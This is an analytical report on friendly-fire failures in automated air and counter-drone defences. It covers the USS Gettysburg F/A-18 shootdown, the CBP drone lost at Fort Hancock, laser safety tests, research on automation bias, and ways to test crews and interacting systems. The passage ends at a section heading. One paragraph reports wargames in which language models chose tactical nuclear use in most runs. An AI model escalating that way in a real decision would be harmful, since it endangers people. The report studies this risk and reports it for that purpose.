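The cruiser USS Gettysburg was responsible for the air defence of the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman and the ships with it in the Red Sea. On the night of 21–22 December 2024, a few hours after American aircraft struck Houthi forces in Yemen, the Houthis retaliated with drones and missiles. The Gettysburg then fired two missiles at two American F/A-18s that were returning to the carrier. One hit its target after both crew members ejected. The other passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the second jet. The cruiser's crew also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire at it, according to Air Force Times, which drew on the Navy investigation released in December 2025.

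Investigators found many equipment faults. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes intermittent failures in the ship's IFF, which could show out-of-date information, fail to display replies in the newer encrypted mode, or fail to match replies with the tracks on the ships' shared radar network. Link 16, the data link through which ships and aircraft exchange positions, had dropped out repeatedly. A landing helicopter had forced the ship to reduce its radar coverage until shortly before the ship fired, and the radar aircraft overhead also had radar trouble. A Navy officer told TWZ that the Navy found the IFF software problem on other ships too.

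The IFF had failed, but the crew thought it was working that night, even though several of them told investigators that it often failed. They also believed that all the friendly aircraft had landed. Air Force Times reports that the display labelled the two jets "unknown". The crew believed the jets "to be enemy anti-ship cruise missiles", according to a passage of the investigation quoted in The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025).

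That conclusion rested partly on missing plans. The carrier's air wing had not sent its air defence briefing to every unit involved, and during the evening commanders moved strike aircraft to defensive duty, which surprised the Gettysburg's captain. The Gettysburg had operated with the rest of the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. An official in the group told investigators that a two-day joint exercise had left no time to try another method when one failed.

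This was partly misplaced trust in a display. Investigators blamed an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. But the published accounts do not describe the captain simply accepting a software recommendation to fire. He decided to shoot, and investigators judged his decision wrong even on the information available to him. No machine learning is known to have been involved, although the Navy has censored parts of the investigation.

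Official and press accounts differ in emphasis. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists too little joint training, weak backup from the crew and poor cohesion as contributing causes. It leaves out the equipment faults, although the Navy was spending more than $55 million to correct the ship's type of combat system. A reader of that summary alone would conclude that better training could have prevented the shootdown. Press accounts also differ on a key quotation about the captain's decision, which TWZ gives as "neither responsible nor prudent" and Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’* gives as "neither reasonable nor prudent".

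### The border agency drone at Fort Hancock

In February 2026, American soldiers used a laser to shoot down a drone near Fort Hancock, Texas, on the Mexican border. The drone belonged to US Customs and Border Protection (CBP). DefenseScoop's *Inside a ‘first of its kind’ counter-drone laser test* (2026) reported that CBP had launched it without notifying the military task force assigned to the border. DroneXL (2026) gives the same explanation, relaying a New York Times report based on accounts from four officials.

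No public account reports an equipment fault. The laser hit what the soldiers aimed at, but they did not know that a friendly drone was there. It is less clear whether poor training contributed. According to AVweb's *Military Downs Customs and Border Protection Drone*, three Democratic members of Congress complained that the White House had bypassed a bill on training counter-drone operators, but no published investigation establishes how well these soldiers had trained. Officials have not disclosed what the display showed, whether the drone transmitted any identity signal, or what type of drone it was. Machine learning is not known to have contributed to the mistake.

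The official statement makes it harder to learn from the case. The Pentagon, CBP and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) referred to a "seemingly threatening" drone in military airspace but did not identify it as the government's own (KERA News, *Pentagon mistakenly brings down Border Patrol drone in West Texas, lawmakers say*, 2026). In a classified briefing on 4 March, the agencies' leaders acknowledged that serious failures between them had contributed to the month's laser incidents, according to a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2026). Senator Tammy Duckworth asked the inspectors general of three departments to investigate.

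Reports disagree about when the Pentagon shot down a Customs and Border Protection (CBP) drone in Texas. Shepardson (2026), in *Senator seeks US watchdog probe into Texas drone incidents*, and CBS News, in *Pentagon shoots down Customs and Border Protection drone in Texas*, give 25 February, but Ding (2026), in *Pentagon and FAA to conduct anti-drone laser tests*, gives the 26th. Members of Congress learned of it on the 26th, which may explain the confusion. Accounts differ more seriously about an earlier incident near El Paso, in which CBP staff fired a laser borrowed from the Pentagon. DefenseScoop reported that they shot down an object later identified as party balloons, but Associated Press' *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026) reports that the shot hit nothing. An analyst counting wrong engagements would need to know which account is correct.

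### What the White Sands test covered

The Pentagon and the FAA tested a high-energy laser at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico on 7 and 8 March to address the FAA's concern that such lasers might endanger airliners. In one part of the test, they fired the laser from its maximum effective range at the grounded fuselage of a Boeing 767 for up to eight seconds. A spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force told DefenseScoop that the laser caused no structural damage. That is useful evidence about the fuselage, but it doesn't cover a shot from close range or the effect on a pilot's eyes.

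In another part of the testing, several aircraft flew behind simulated enemy targets. The laser has an automatic shut-off that prevents the operator from firing when it detects ADS-B signals from an aircraft in the laser's path. The testers got an extra, unplanned check when the laser shut down while tracking a target but not firing. They eventually traced the cause to an aircraft approaching Albuquerque, far beyond the laser's reach, that had come within about one degree of where the laser was pointing.

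At 100 kilometres, one degree spans about 1.7 kilometres of sky, so the shut-off can stop the laser for aircraft that the laser could not harm. Near a busy airport, this could take away much of a defence's firing time, and an enemy could try to trigger the shut-off with false ADS-B signals. Testers should record how often the shut-off blocks justified shots as well as wrong ones.

On 10 April the FAA (2026) announced that the laser's safety controls worked and that the system did not pose "undue risk to passenger aircraft". The task force declined to release the resulting agreement (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon, FAA sign safety agreement over counter-drone laser*, 2026). The agencies have not published the test results either, so outsiders can't check them.

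The conclusion also doesn't fully cover what happened at Fort Hancock, where the friendly aircraft hit was a drone. The task force's deputy director said that the test included threatening, friendly and unknown aircraft, but the published accounts describe only the shut-off triggered by ADS-B. The shut-off would have saved CBP's drone only if the drone was transmitting ADS-B. A test closer to the incident would have used a friendly drone that had no transponder and that the crew had not been told about.

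By September the laser was in regular use on the border. Military officials told CBS News that it had shot down 11 drones in less than two weeks and that they now coordinated regularly with the FAA. CBS News' *Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75% after U.S. uses laser weapon* (2026) calls the August shots the system's debut, which is hard to reconcile with its use in February unless the officials meant a particular laser or the first shots at genuinely suspicious drones. To judge whether coordination now works, we would also need to know how many friendly drones flew within range and returned safely.

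### Automation bias and loss of vigilance

In each of these cases, people had the power to stop a mistaken shot. One reason they might not use that power is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence contradicts it. This bias leads to errors of commission, in which an operator follows a wrong recommendation, such as to fire at a jet that the software has labelled a missile, and errors of omission, in which an operator misses something because the machine gave no warning.

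In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students watch instruments in a simulated flying task and respond to certain events. Some students had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, those students responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction that the instruments contradicted, they followed it about 65% of the time.

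Trained professionals do this too. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from AI, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right but only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. The radiologists also had more time than an air defence crew has.

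In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) used a task closer to identification in war. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice attributed to either a human analyst or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task and the adviser's described competence also affected how much people relied on the advice.

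The result is a reason to be wary of short training courses, since a crew that has learned just enough to operate a system may trust it more than either a novice or an expert would. But the participants were members of the public answering a survey. They had not trained together, they were not under attack, and no lives depended on their answers. The study is therefore better evidence that knowledge changes trust than of how large the effect would be in a command post.

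Loss of vigilance is a separate problem that can occur without any automation. Mackworth (1948), in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, had people watch a pointer move in steps around a dial and report when it occasionally jumped twice as far. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second. Automation can make conditions worse for vigilance, because software that handles nearly everything leaves the operator little to do except wait for its rare mistakes.

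Hawley traces Patriot's problems to this change of role. As engineers automated more functions over 25 years, they left operators the tasks the software could not handle, but paid little attention to whether people could do them. His account makes it hard to blame the operators alone, since they largely did what the Army had taught them. Because it rests on documents, interviews and observation, it can explain how automation bias may have arisen, but not how many crews would have spared the aircraft with a different display or better training.

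If software is right 99 times in 100 and the operator has no other information, accepting its label is sensible, even when the label turns out to be wrong. Operators show bias when they ignore evidence they had or could have obtained in time. Testers therefore need to log what each person saw on screen and heard over the headset to tell biased decisions from reasonable ones.

### Can a human veto prevent mistakes when seconds remain?

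Governments and companies often offer a human veto as the safeguard against wrong engagements. How much it helps depends on whether the person has different information from the software and enough time to use it. Suppose the software wrongly engages 1 in 100 friendly drones. If the operator stops 90% of those mistakes, the rate falls to 1 in 1,000, which is the depot's limit. An operator who sees only the same missing IFF reply and label as the software might stop just 10%, which leaves the rate at 9 in 1,000.

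Time also limits the veto. The depot's earlier timetable allowed three seconds for the decision to fire. Asking a neighbouring unit whether it has a drone in the air could easily take 20 seconds, in which the depot's fastest attacker would fly 2.6 kilometres. The veto is therefore useful only against errors the operator can recognise at a glance, such as an "enemy missile" flying slowly along a friendly return route.

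More time alone does not guarantee that a crew will stop a mistaken engagement. On the night of the Gettysburg shootdown, someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Investigators quoted by Air Force Times found that the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. The two missile launches were only about a minute apart, so even a prompt order might have come too late to save the second jet. A crew defending against autonomous weapons, with several engagements under way at once, would have even less time.

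People also make these mistakes without automation. The Defense Science Board records that, in the same war in which Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, the crew of a US aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile system and fired on it. At Fort Hancock, no reported software error led the soldiers to fire. A tired, frightened crew that has been under missile attack all evening may see missiles where there are none. At White Sands, by contrast, the machine could prevent the operator from firing.

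This is a good argument against assuming that manual control is safer, but it doesn't show that automation is safer. Software can repeat one mistake at every site that uses it, and in 2003 Patriot's automatic mode was poorly suited to airspace full of friendly aircraft. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) contrasted Patriot with Aegis, the Navy combat system on the Gettysburg, and treated the Navy's closer human control as the better approach. A month after the paper was published, the Gettysburg shot down the F/A-18. The incident shows that close human control can't make up for missing information, though one incident doesn't refute the paper's comparison.

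The sensible safeguard is to decide more in advance. Commanders can require a valid reason to judge an aircraft hostile before any shot, so that failing to answer IFF is never enough by itself. They can bar the defence from firing into certain routes while friendly aircraft are using those routes. A shut-off like the one at White Sands can block shots at aircraft that transmit a civilian signal. The operator can then use the few remaining seconds on cases these rules don't cover. Each rule may also let some attackers through, so testers have to measure how many.

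### Testing the crew with the machine

An identification test should use the whole crew at its normal stations, with the usual displays, radios and headquarters. Testers then add friendly and civilian aircraft to the raid. At the depot, a raid of 12 hostile drones might also include four returning friendly drones, a medical helicopter and an airliner. Some friendly drones should have a working IFF transponder, some a broken one and some none. At least one should be missing from the flight list, as CBP's drone was.

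Nobody should fire at a real aircraft with people aboard, so testers can add the helicopter and airliner as simulated tracks and use real drones for the rest. The weapons are disconnected, and pressing the fire button only records a shot. A safety officer who knows the whole plan must be able to stop the run. The crew should know that faults may occur during the trial, but not which faults or when.

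The three cases and the White Sands test suggest what to insert:

| Event | Where it comes from | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| All IFF replies stop | Patriot, Gettysburg | Time until the crew notices and warns other units |
| IFF shows old positions or attaches a reply to the wrong track | Gettysburg | Friendly aircraft engaged, and hostile ones accepted as friends |
| Another agency launches a drone without notice | Fort Hancock | Whether the crew asks before firing, and how long the answer takes |
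| The software labels a friendly aircraft as a missile | Patriot | Share of labels corrected before the shot |
| A friendly pilot calls for a halt | Gettysburg | Time from the call until every weapon stops |
| A civilian signal appears behind a hostile drone | White Sands | Firing time lost, and attackers that get through as a result |

A partial IFF failure is more dangerous than a complete one, which is easier to notice because every friendly aircraft stops replying at once. If the screen still shows replies from most aircraft, the crew may assume that the one silent drone is hostile. Tests should include both kinds of failure, with and without a display that warns the crew when IFF data are old or missing. If the warning halves the number of friendly drones engaged, changing the display may be a cheaper remedy than months of extra training.

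Wrong recommendations have to be rare in the test. If the software is wrong every third time, the crew will soon stop believing it, and the test will measure distrust that would not exist in service. Suppose testers insert one wrong label for every 49 correct ones. To show with 95% confidence that crews correct at least 90% of wrong labels, the testers need 29 corrections in 29 attempts, which means 1,450 labels in all. Simulated tracks make that many labels practical. The 29 wrong labels should be spread over many crews, since a crew that realises early that errors are being planted will probably keep catching them.

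The labels should be wrong in both directions. A crew tested only on friends mislabelled as enemies could score perfectly by refusing every shot.

Shift changes need a separate test. The outgoing crew may know that a friendly drone is late or that the IFF failed an hour ago, but the incoming crew will know this only if they are told. Testers can insert the same fault ten minutes before the handover in a random half of the runs and ten minutes after it in the rest. They should also insert some faults after two quiet hours to measure the loss of vigilance. If crews correct 80% of wrong labels early in a shift but only 50% late in it, shorter shifts may prevent more mistakes than better software would.

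To find out whether the crew improves on the software, testers should run the same scenarios three ways: with the software alone, with a crew that sees the sensor data but no recommendations, and with the crew and software together. The second and third runs need different crews, because a crew that did both would remember the answers. The following invented results are for 100 friendly and 100 hostile drones.

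| | Friendly drones engaged | Hostile drones let through |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 4 | 6 |
| Crew alone | 7 | 15 |
| Crew and software together | 3 | 8 |

The crew and software together engage one friendly drone fewer than the software does alone, but that total doesn't show what the crew did. The crew may have corrected two of the software's four mistakes and added one of its own by overruling a correct label. The combination also let two more attackers through. Whether that is an improvement depends on how the owners weigh the two kinds of error, and they would need many more runs to be sure that such small differences were not luck.

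Testers should time each correction and check whether it came soon enough to prevent the shot. Suppose the defence wrongly labels 30 friendly aircraft as hostile, and crews have three seconds to veto each shot. They correct 12 labels within three seconds, 12 later and six not at all. A supplier could report that crews corrected 80% of the errors, but they corrected only 40% in time. An average decision time would also hide this, particularly if it left out the six errors that crews never corrected.

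## Finding failures that arise when automated systems interact

A defence can fail even when every part does what its designers intended. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a planned Navy test in which a pilot aimed at the aircraft ahead and tried to fire a dummy missile. Apparently nobody knew that the software would substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile. Testing the pilot, the missiles and the software separately would have found nothing wrong.

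Counter-drone defences can fail in many such ways because a battery shares the air and the radio spectrum with neighbouring batteries, friendly drones and an enemy who also uses automation. The evidence is much stronger for some of these failures than for others.

| Failure | Strongest public evidence |
|---|---|
| Jammers disable friendly drones | Documented in war |
| Diverted drones land in a third country | Documented in war |
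| Interference creates a target that isn't there | Documented in war |
| Decoys draw fire until ammunition runs out | Use of decoys documented in war; a battery emptied by them, argued only |
| Interceptors pursue the same target | Seen in simulation |
| Interceptors pursue each other | Argued only |
| Opposing systems react faster than crews can follow | Reported in a wargame; argued for real weapons |

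### How working parts defeat each other

Soldiers on both sides in Ukraine have reported losing drones to their own army's jammers, because friendly and enemy drones often use the same frequencies. A jammer and an interceptor drone can each pass a trial alone but fail together because the jammer cuts the link that guides the interceptor. Testers therefore need to do some runs with every friendly transmitter switched on, including those of the neighbouring unit.

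Jamming can also move the danger elsewhere. In August 2025 a drone crashed in a field in Estonia, and Estonian officials thought it was probably a Ukrainian drone bound for Russia that Russian jamming had thrown off course. A trial would count that jamming as a success, because the drone missed its target. But a drone with 20 minutes of power left can travel another 60 kilometres at 50 metres per second. The log should record where each diverted drone comes down as well as whether it missed the depot.

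A defence can hit every target and still lose if it uses up its interceptors on decoys. If the depot has 20 interceptors and shoots down 20 decoys without a miss, it has nothing left for the armed drones behind them. To test for this, crews should begin some runs with half their interceptors gone and continue until none are left.

Interceptors waste shots when several choose the same target, as happened in the MIT Lincoln Laboratory simulation when each pursued the nearest attacker. They might also pursue each other. In the demonstrations at Fort Bragg, two Bumblebee interceptors chased a third that played the enemy, and recognition software trained on such footage could learn to classify Bumblebees as targets. Two neighbouring batteries should fly unarmed interceptors in the same airspace to check whether they pursue each other.

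Friendly radars can create a false target. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, describes the Patriot shootdown of a US Navy F/A-18 in 2003. After an earlier shootdown, Patriot crews kept their systems on standby to prevent automatic fire. A false track of an incoming missile then appeared, likely caused by electromagnetic interference, perhaps because units had placed their radars in an unusual arrangement. The operator switched the battery from standby to ready, but its firing mode was automatic, so it fired at once. Investigators could not establish why the missile then hit the F/A-18, which was nearby. Hawley instead reports that the system classified the F/A-18 itself as a ballistic missile, in which case better classification software might have saved the pilot. Scharre's account places the fault in how the radars, the firing mode and the operator worked together.

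### Exchanges faster than a crew

Strategists worry most about an exchange between two automated systems that neither side's crew can follow. According to CNAS, Chinese scholars call the point at which combat becomes too fast for humans to control a battlefield "singularity", and some Americans call it "hyperwar". Both terms describe a prediction rather than an observed event.

In an invented example of how this could happen, two armies face each other across a border, and each has software that launches two interceptors at every unknown object. One drone strays across. The first army launches two interceptors, the second army's software detects two unknown objects and launches four, and the number keeps doubling. If each exchange takes 10 seconds, the sixth launch comes after a minute and puts 64 interceptors in the air. A crew that needed 30 seconds to understand the screen would by then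 have seen only eight launched in the latest exchange.

Whether an exchange grows or dies out depends on the average number of launches that each launch provokes. If the average is 2, the exchange grows until one side runs out of interceptors. If it is 0.8, the exchange dies out after an average of four further launches (0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 4). Testing either defence alone can't measure this average, and every launch in the example would pass as a correct response to a real object. Engineers can estimate the average by connecting two copies of the command software in a simulation and letting each respond to the other, although the enemy's software may behave differently.

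Scharre takes his evidence for such spirals from the stock market. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index fell nearly 10% in minutes. Regulators found that an automated program had sold in 20 minutes what would normally take hours to sell, and that high-speed trading programs then drove prices down further. Other researchers dispute how much each factor contributed, and American prosecutors later charged a London trader with manipulating the market. Regulators responded with "circuit breakers" that halt trading when prices fall too fast. Armies have no regulator to halt both sides, so each would have to build in its own limits.

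### When two layers miss the same drones

Armies often rely on layers of defence so that the second can catch what the first misses. Suppose each of two layers stops 90% of 40 drones. If their errors are independent, the average number that get past both is:

40 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.4

Now suppose that 5% of the drones, or two of the 40, are invisible to both layers, perhaps because both use the same recognition model. Each layer still stops 90% overall, so each misses four drones: the two invisible ones and an average of two of the other 38. The average number of leakers becomes:

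2 + 38 × (2/38)² = 2.1

Five times as many drones get through, although neither layer's score has changed. A third layer with the same blind spot would hardly help, since the two invisible drones would get past it too. A third layer that stopped 90% of the drones by an unrelated method would cut the average number getting through to about 0.2.

Testers can see the shared weakness if they record how each layer performs against each drone. If the layers' errors were independent, the second layer would stop 90% of the drones that get past the first. In the example, it stops only about 47%. Testers should therefore send the same drones against both layers and compare the misses, instead of testing the layers separately and multiplying their miss rates.

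Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and it can affect equipment as well as software. Leveson and Thomas describe aircraft batteries that malfunctioned twice within two weeks in 2013, although the manufacturer had estimated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours. A separate system should have cleared the smoke, but the battery fault also shut down the unit that powered that system. A counter-drone layer may likewise share a generator, clock or data link with the layer it is meant to back up.

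### One faulty update for the whole fleet

Common-cause failure happens easily with software because every battery can receive the same fault on the same day. Suppose an army has 50 batteries, and any new version of the software has a 2% chance of containing a fault that disables every battery running it. If each battery had its own independently written version, one would fail on average, and the chance of ten or more failing together would be below one in a million. If all 50 receive the same version, the average is still one, but there is a 2% chance of losing all 50.

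In a similar case reported by Scharre, eight F-22 fighters on their first Pacific deployment lost their onboard computers when they crossed the international date line. Having eight copies of the software gave no protection, because all eight encountered the same condition at nearly the same time.

An army can limit the damage by updating five batteries first and waiting a week. A fault that disables batteries straight away would then affect five of them instead of 50. During that week, though, the other 45 keep whatever weakness the update was meant to correct. The wait is also poor protection against rare faults. If a fault appears in one raid out of 200 and each of the five batteries faces one raid a day, there is only a 16% chance that it appears during the week (1 − 0.995³⁵). Keeping some batteries on different software would also help with rare faults, but it would require separate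 training and maintenance, and two suppliers who trained their models on the same public recordings might still share a blind spot.

### Are such accidents inevitable?

Scharre bases his argument about operational risk on damage potential, which is the harm a system could do after it begins to fail and before a person can correct it. This depends on the weapon's power and reach, how fast it fires, how much ammunition it has, and how long people take to notice and intervene. The depot's two firing channels each take 6 seconds per engagement, so together they can fire 20 times in a minute. If the crew took a minute to realise that the software was firing at friendly drones, all 20 interceptors would be gone.

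Multiplying by the number of identical batteries gives the number of wrong shots the whole fleet could fire, here 1,000. Scharre considers this the main difference between machines and people. A person may make a terrible mistake, but thousands of people are very unlikely to make the same one in the same way at the same moment. He therefore wants a person in the loop as a fail-safe, who can stop a second wrong shot even if they don't prevent the first. He credits Patriot's operators with doing this in 2003.

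The contrast is slightly overstated, because armies train people to think alike. The "rote drills" that investigators criticised in Patriot units could have led many crews to trust the same wrong label. This does not undermine Scharre's weaker claim that people vary more than copies of a program do, and that a pause for human approval gives someone a chance to notice a pattern.

Scharre borrows much of his reasoning from the sociologist Charles Perrow, whose 1980s theory of "normal accidents" held that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. The parts of such systems interact in ways that nobody can fully foresee, and one event leads to the next with no slack in which to intervene. His leading example was the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A leaking seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which shut off the cooling pumps. Someone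 had left a valve for the emergency cooling closed, and a repair tag hid its indicator light. A pressure valve then stuck open and its indicator failed. All this took 13 seconds, but the operators did not discover the stuck valve for two hours and 20 minutes. Each fault was minor, and several of the automatic safety devices worked as intended.

A battery of automated interceptors seems to fit the description, particularly once it exchanges data with neighbouring batteries. But the theory is hard to test because it predicts that an accident will happen eventually without giving a rate. Any accident counts in its favour, while even a decade without one doesn't count against it. Without a rate, the theory also can't help a commander work out which of two batteries will fail less often.

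Researchers on high-reliability organisations reply that some dangerous systems have run for decades with remarkably few accidents. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin of the University of California, Berkeley, began studying American aircraft carriers and air traffic control in the 1980s. On a carrier, young crews with high turnover land jets on a moving deck, often at night. The researchers attributed the carriers' safety record to constant practice, open reporting of small errors, several people checking the same thing, and a habit of letting whoever knows most take charge in an emergency. Even a junior sailor who sees something on the deck can stop a landing.

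In the Nautilus Institute's *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Nancy Leveson writes that false alarms in nuclear command systems never led to a loss in 50 years, mostly because the systems' designers were very conservative. The political scientist Scott Sagan came to a less reassuring conclusion in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He examined near-accidents with American nuclear weapons and concluded that they supported Perrow's view better than that of his critics.

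Much of what protects a carrier's crew is missing from a counter-drone battery in war. Sailors practise the same landings thousands of times, but a battery's crew may face different drones every few months. A sailor has seconds to stop a landing, and an exchange between two automated systems may not allow even that. Leveson credits caution and warns against "sexy, new, and untrustworthy engineering techniques", a warning that also applies to the newest defences. High-reliability practices, especially reporting near-misses, are worth copying, but they depend on people having time to use what they know. Loosening the coupling, as Perrow proposes, would create some of that time.

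### What wargames can show about escalation

The best-known attempt to study automated forces in a crisis is a wargame by RAND, an American research institute, which published the results in 2020 as *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. The players played out a future conflict in which China faced the United States and Japan, and all three had many autonomous systems. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation has given a move-by-move account of the game.

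In a wargame, the United States and Japan put their ships' missile defences on fully autonomous settings during an exercise, while China watched. China's decision software then sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, which baffled the Americans. When the blockade failed, China began unrestricted submarine operations, in which an unmanned Japanese cargo ship sank. It also shot down unmanned aircraft that were hunting its submarines. The United States and Japan responded by sinking a Chinese submarine with people aboard, causing the first deaths of the game. China fired missiles at both fleets, which withdrew. When play stopped, the American side was considering an attack on China's aircraft carriers.

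RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. The Sasakawa account places more emphasis on two other causes. The Americans couldn't tell what China's software was trying to achieve, and attacking machines seemed to have few consequences until the response killed people. The account also reports that the United States and Japan lost the initiative to China because they kept more decisions with people, an approach RAND considered less likely to cause escalation.

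A game like this can reveal a chain of events that planners had not considered, but not how likely that chain is. The outcome depended on the participants, who had to imagine how autonomous systems would behave, and a different Chinese team might have skipped the blockade. RAND calls the work exploratory. To find out whether automation caused the escalation, researchers would need to run many games of the same crisis, half of them without autonomous systems. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a step in that direction. The Washington think tank ran a set of crisis games in early 2023 as a randomised trial with experienced players.

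More recent games let language models make the decisions, and their results conflict. League and Dawson (2026) report in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that 95% of Kenneth Payne's simulations ended with the use of tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson set up their own border crisis between two nuclear states, the models found ways to avoid war, even after one side received extra nuclear weapons. The models used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson ordered that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. The researchers suspect that the goals written into a game matter more than the model's own tendencies, but they played only a few runs of each version and say they can't separate the explanations. In the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), a single game about a crisis in the Taiwan Strait, human players kept escalating while the AI tried to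 limit the confrontation.

None of these later games tested the danger that RAND named. A language model that advises a president over several turns is very different from two batteries that respond to each other in seconds. The games do show that anyone who simulates batteries should vary the goals and the permitted moves before attributing the outcome to the software.

### Analysing an interceptor battery

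Wargames and simulations reveal only the interactions that happen to occur in them. Analysts can use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to look for dangerous interactions before anyone builds or flies anything. They treat safety as a control problem and look for commands that could lead to harm even when the equipment works. Older methods usually assume that accidents begin with a broken part, and estimate how often each part breaks. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) sets out four steps, which the depot's battery can illustrate.

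The analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent. At the depot, these losses are an armed drone reaching the tanks or the crew's quarters, the battery hitting a friendly or civilian aircraft, wreckage or a diverted drone hurting people elsewhere, and the battery running out of interceptors during a raid.

They then draw the control structure, a diagram of which people and systems command which others. Headquarters commands the battery's crew, the crew commands the software, and the software commands the launcher, the interceptors and a jammer. Information such as tracks, IFF replies and the number of interceptors left flows back. Each controller acts on its own picture of the situation, and accidents often happen when that picture is wrong.

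For the third step, *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* lists four ways in which a command can be dangerous. The controller may fail to give it, give it when it is unsafe, give it too early or too late, or stop it too soon or keep it on too long. Three of the battery's commands produce this table:

| Command | Not given | Given when unsafe | Too early or too late | Wrong duration |
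|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | An attacker reaches the tanks | A friendly drone is in the interceptor's path | The attacker is too close to stop | Does not apply |
| Abort | An interceptor hits a friendly drone | An armed drone gets through | The interceptor has already struck | Does not apply |
| Jam | A radio-controlled attacker flies on | An interceptor still needs its radio link | Jamming begins just before an interceptor's camera finds the target | Friendly drones returning after the raid lose their links |

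Finally, the analysts look for causes. For example, an interceptor might hit a friendly drone because its attack is not aborted. The crew may not know the drone is there, because the link to the neighbouring unit is down and the screen still shows the drone's last reported position. Or the crew may see the drone and press the abort button, but the interceptor never receives the order because the jammer is running. In the second case, the crew, the jammer and the interceptor have all worked as intended, and the abort button would have passed a trial run without jamming.

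Testers design a test for each cause. To test the stale position, they cut the neighbour's link without warning the crew and time how long the crew takes to notice. To test the abort, they launch unarmed interceptors, switch on the jammer, and order an abort at several points in the flight. If the orders don't get through, engineers could make each interceptor turn away unless it receives a "continue" signal every two seconds. The analysts must then go through the table again, because an enemy could jam the "continue" signal and turn away every interceptor at once.

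The method has been applied to missile defence. *A System-Theoretic Hazard Analysis Methodology for a Non-advocate Safety Assessment* (Pereira, Lee and Howard, 2006) sets out a version for the American ballistic missile defence system, which combines elements that different teams developed separately. McCarthy's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *A system theoretic safety analysis of friendly fire prevention* (2013), examines ground-based missile systems. Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found, plus others, and cost much less. Both advocate the method, so a buyer might want independent confirmation. STPA can show that a jammer could block an abort, but it gives no probabilities, so testers still have to find out how often this happens.

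### Limits on area, time and shots

Since no analysis will find every interaction, armies also limit what an automated weapon can do before a person has to step in. Scharre compares two weapons that attack radars. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar its operator has already chosen. The Harpy can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. If both had a flaw that made them mistake civilian transmitters for enemy radars, the Harpy would have far more time and a much larger area in which to find one.

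Limiting the area in which the battery may fire helps protect friendly and civilian aircraft by keeping it from firing where they are likely to be, but can leave too little time for a second shot. Suppose the depot's battery may engage only drones within 3 kilometres. The fastest attacker flies at 130 metres per second and must be stopped at least 564 metres away, which leaves 18.7 seconds, enough for two interceptor flights of 8 seconds. Reducing the limit to 2 kilometres leaves 11 seconds, enough for one flight. If each interceptor has an independent 80% chance of stopping a drone, the defence stops 80% of the drones it detects instead of 96%. A protected corridor for returning aircraft carries a different risk, because an enemy who discovers it can fly down it.

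A time limit can apply to each interceptor or to the whole battery. An interceptor that stops searching after 10 seconds can't go on to find a friendly drone, but it also loses the chance of a second pass, and some of the Bumblebees at Fort Benning needed a later attempt to hit. For the battery, automatic fire might expire after 10 minutes unless the crew renews it. A tired crew may forget and think the battery is ready when it is waiting for their approval, so the display has to show how much time is left.

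A limit on shots caps the damage most directly. If the launcher stops after four automatic shots until the crew approves more, a fault can waste at most four interceptors instead of 20. Across 50 batteries, the maximum falls from 1,000 wrong shots to 200. The shot counter should be a simple device in the launcher, separate from the command software, because otherwise one fault could disable both.

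The depot's staff can calculate how much the cap reduces the number of drones stopped. Against 12 simultaneous drones, the depot's two channels complete ten engagements in the 30 seconds available. With the cap, they complete four in 12 seconds and then wait for approval. Even if the crew approves more within 3 seconds, there is time for only four others. The total is then eight engagements, and the average number of drones stopped falls from 8 to 6.4. Asking for approval after the second engagement, while two more are under way, would avoid the pause, but the crew would have less information when deciding. Four cheap decoys can also use up the allowance just before the real attack.

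The 200 wrong shots that remain would still be a disaster, so an army might add a circuit breaker that suspends automatic fire everywhere if several batteries report the same strange behaviour. An enemy could try to trigger it by staging odd incidents at three sites and then attacking the other 47. Returning the batteries to human approval would be safer than switching them off. Testers can measure the effect of each limit by running the same raid with and without it, then repeating both runs with a planted fault that makes the software fire at friendly drones.

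## Deciding whether to field the system and checking it in service

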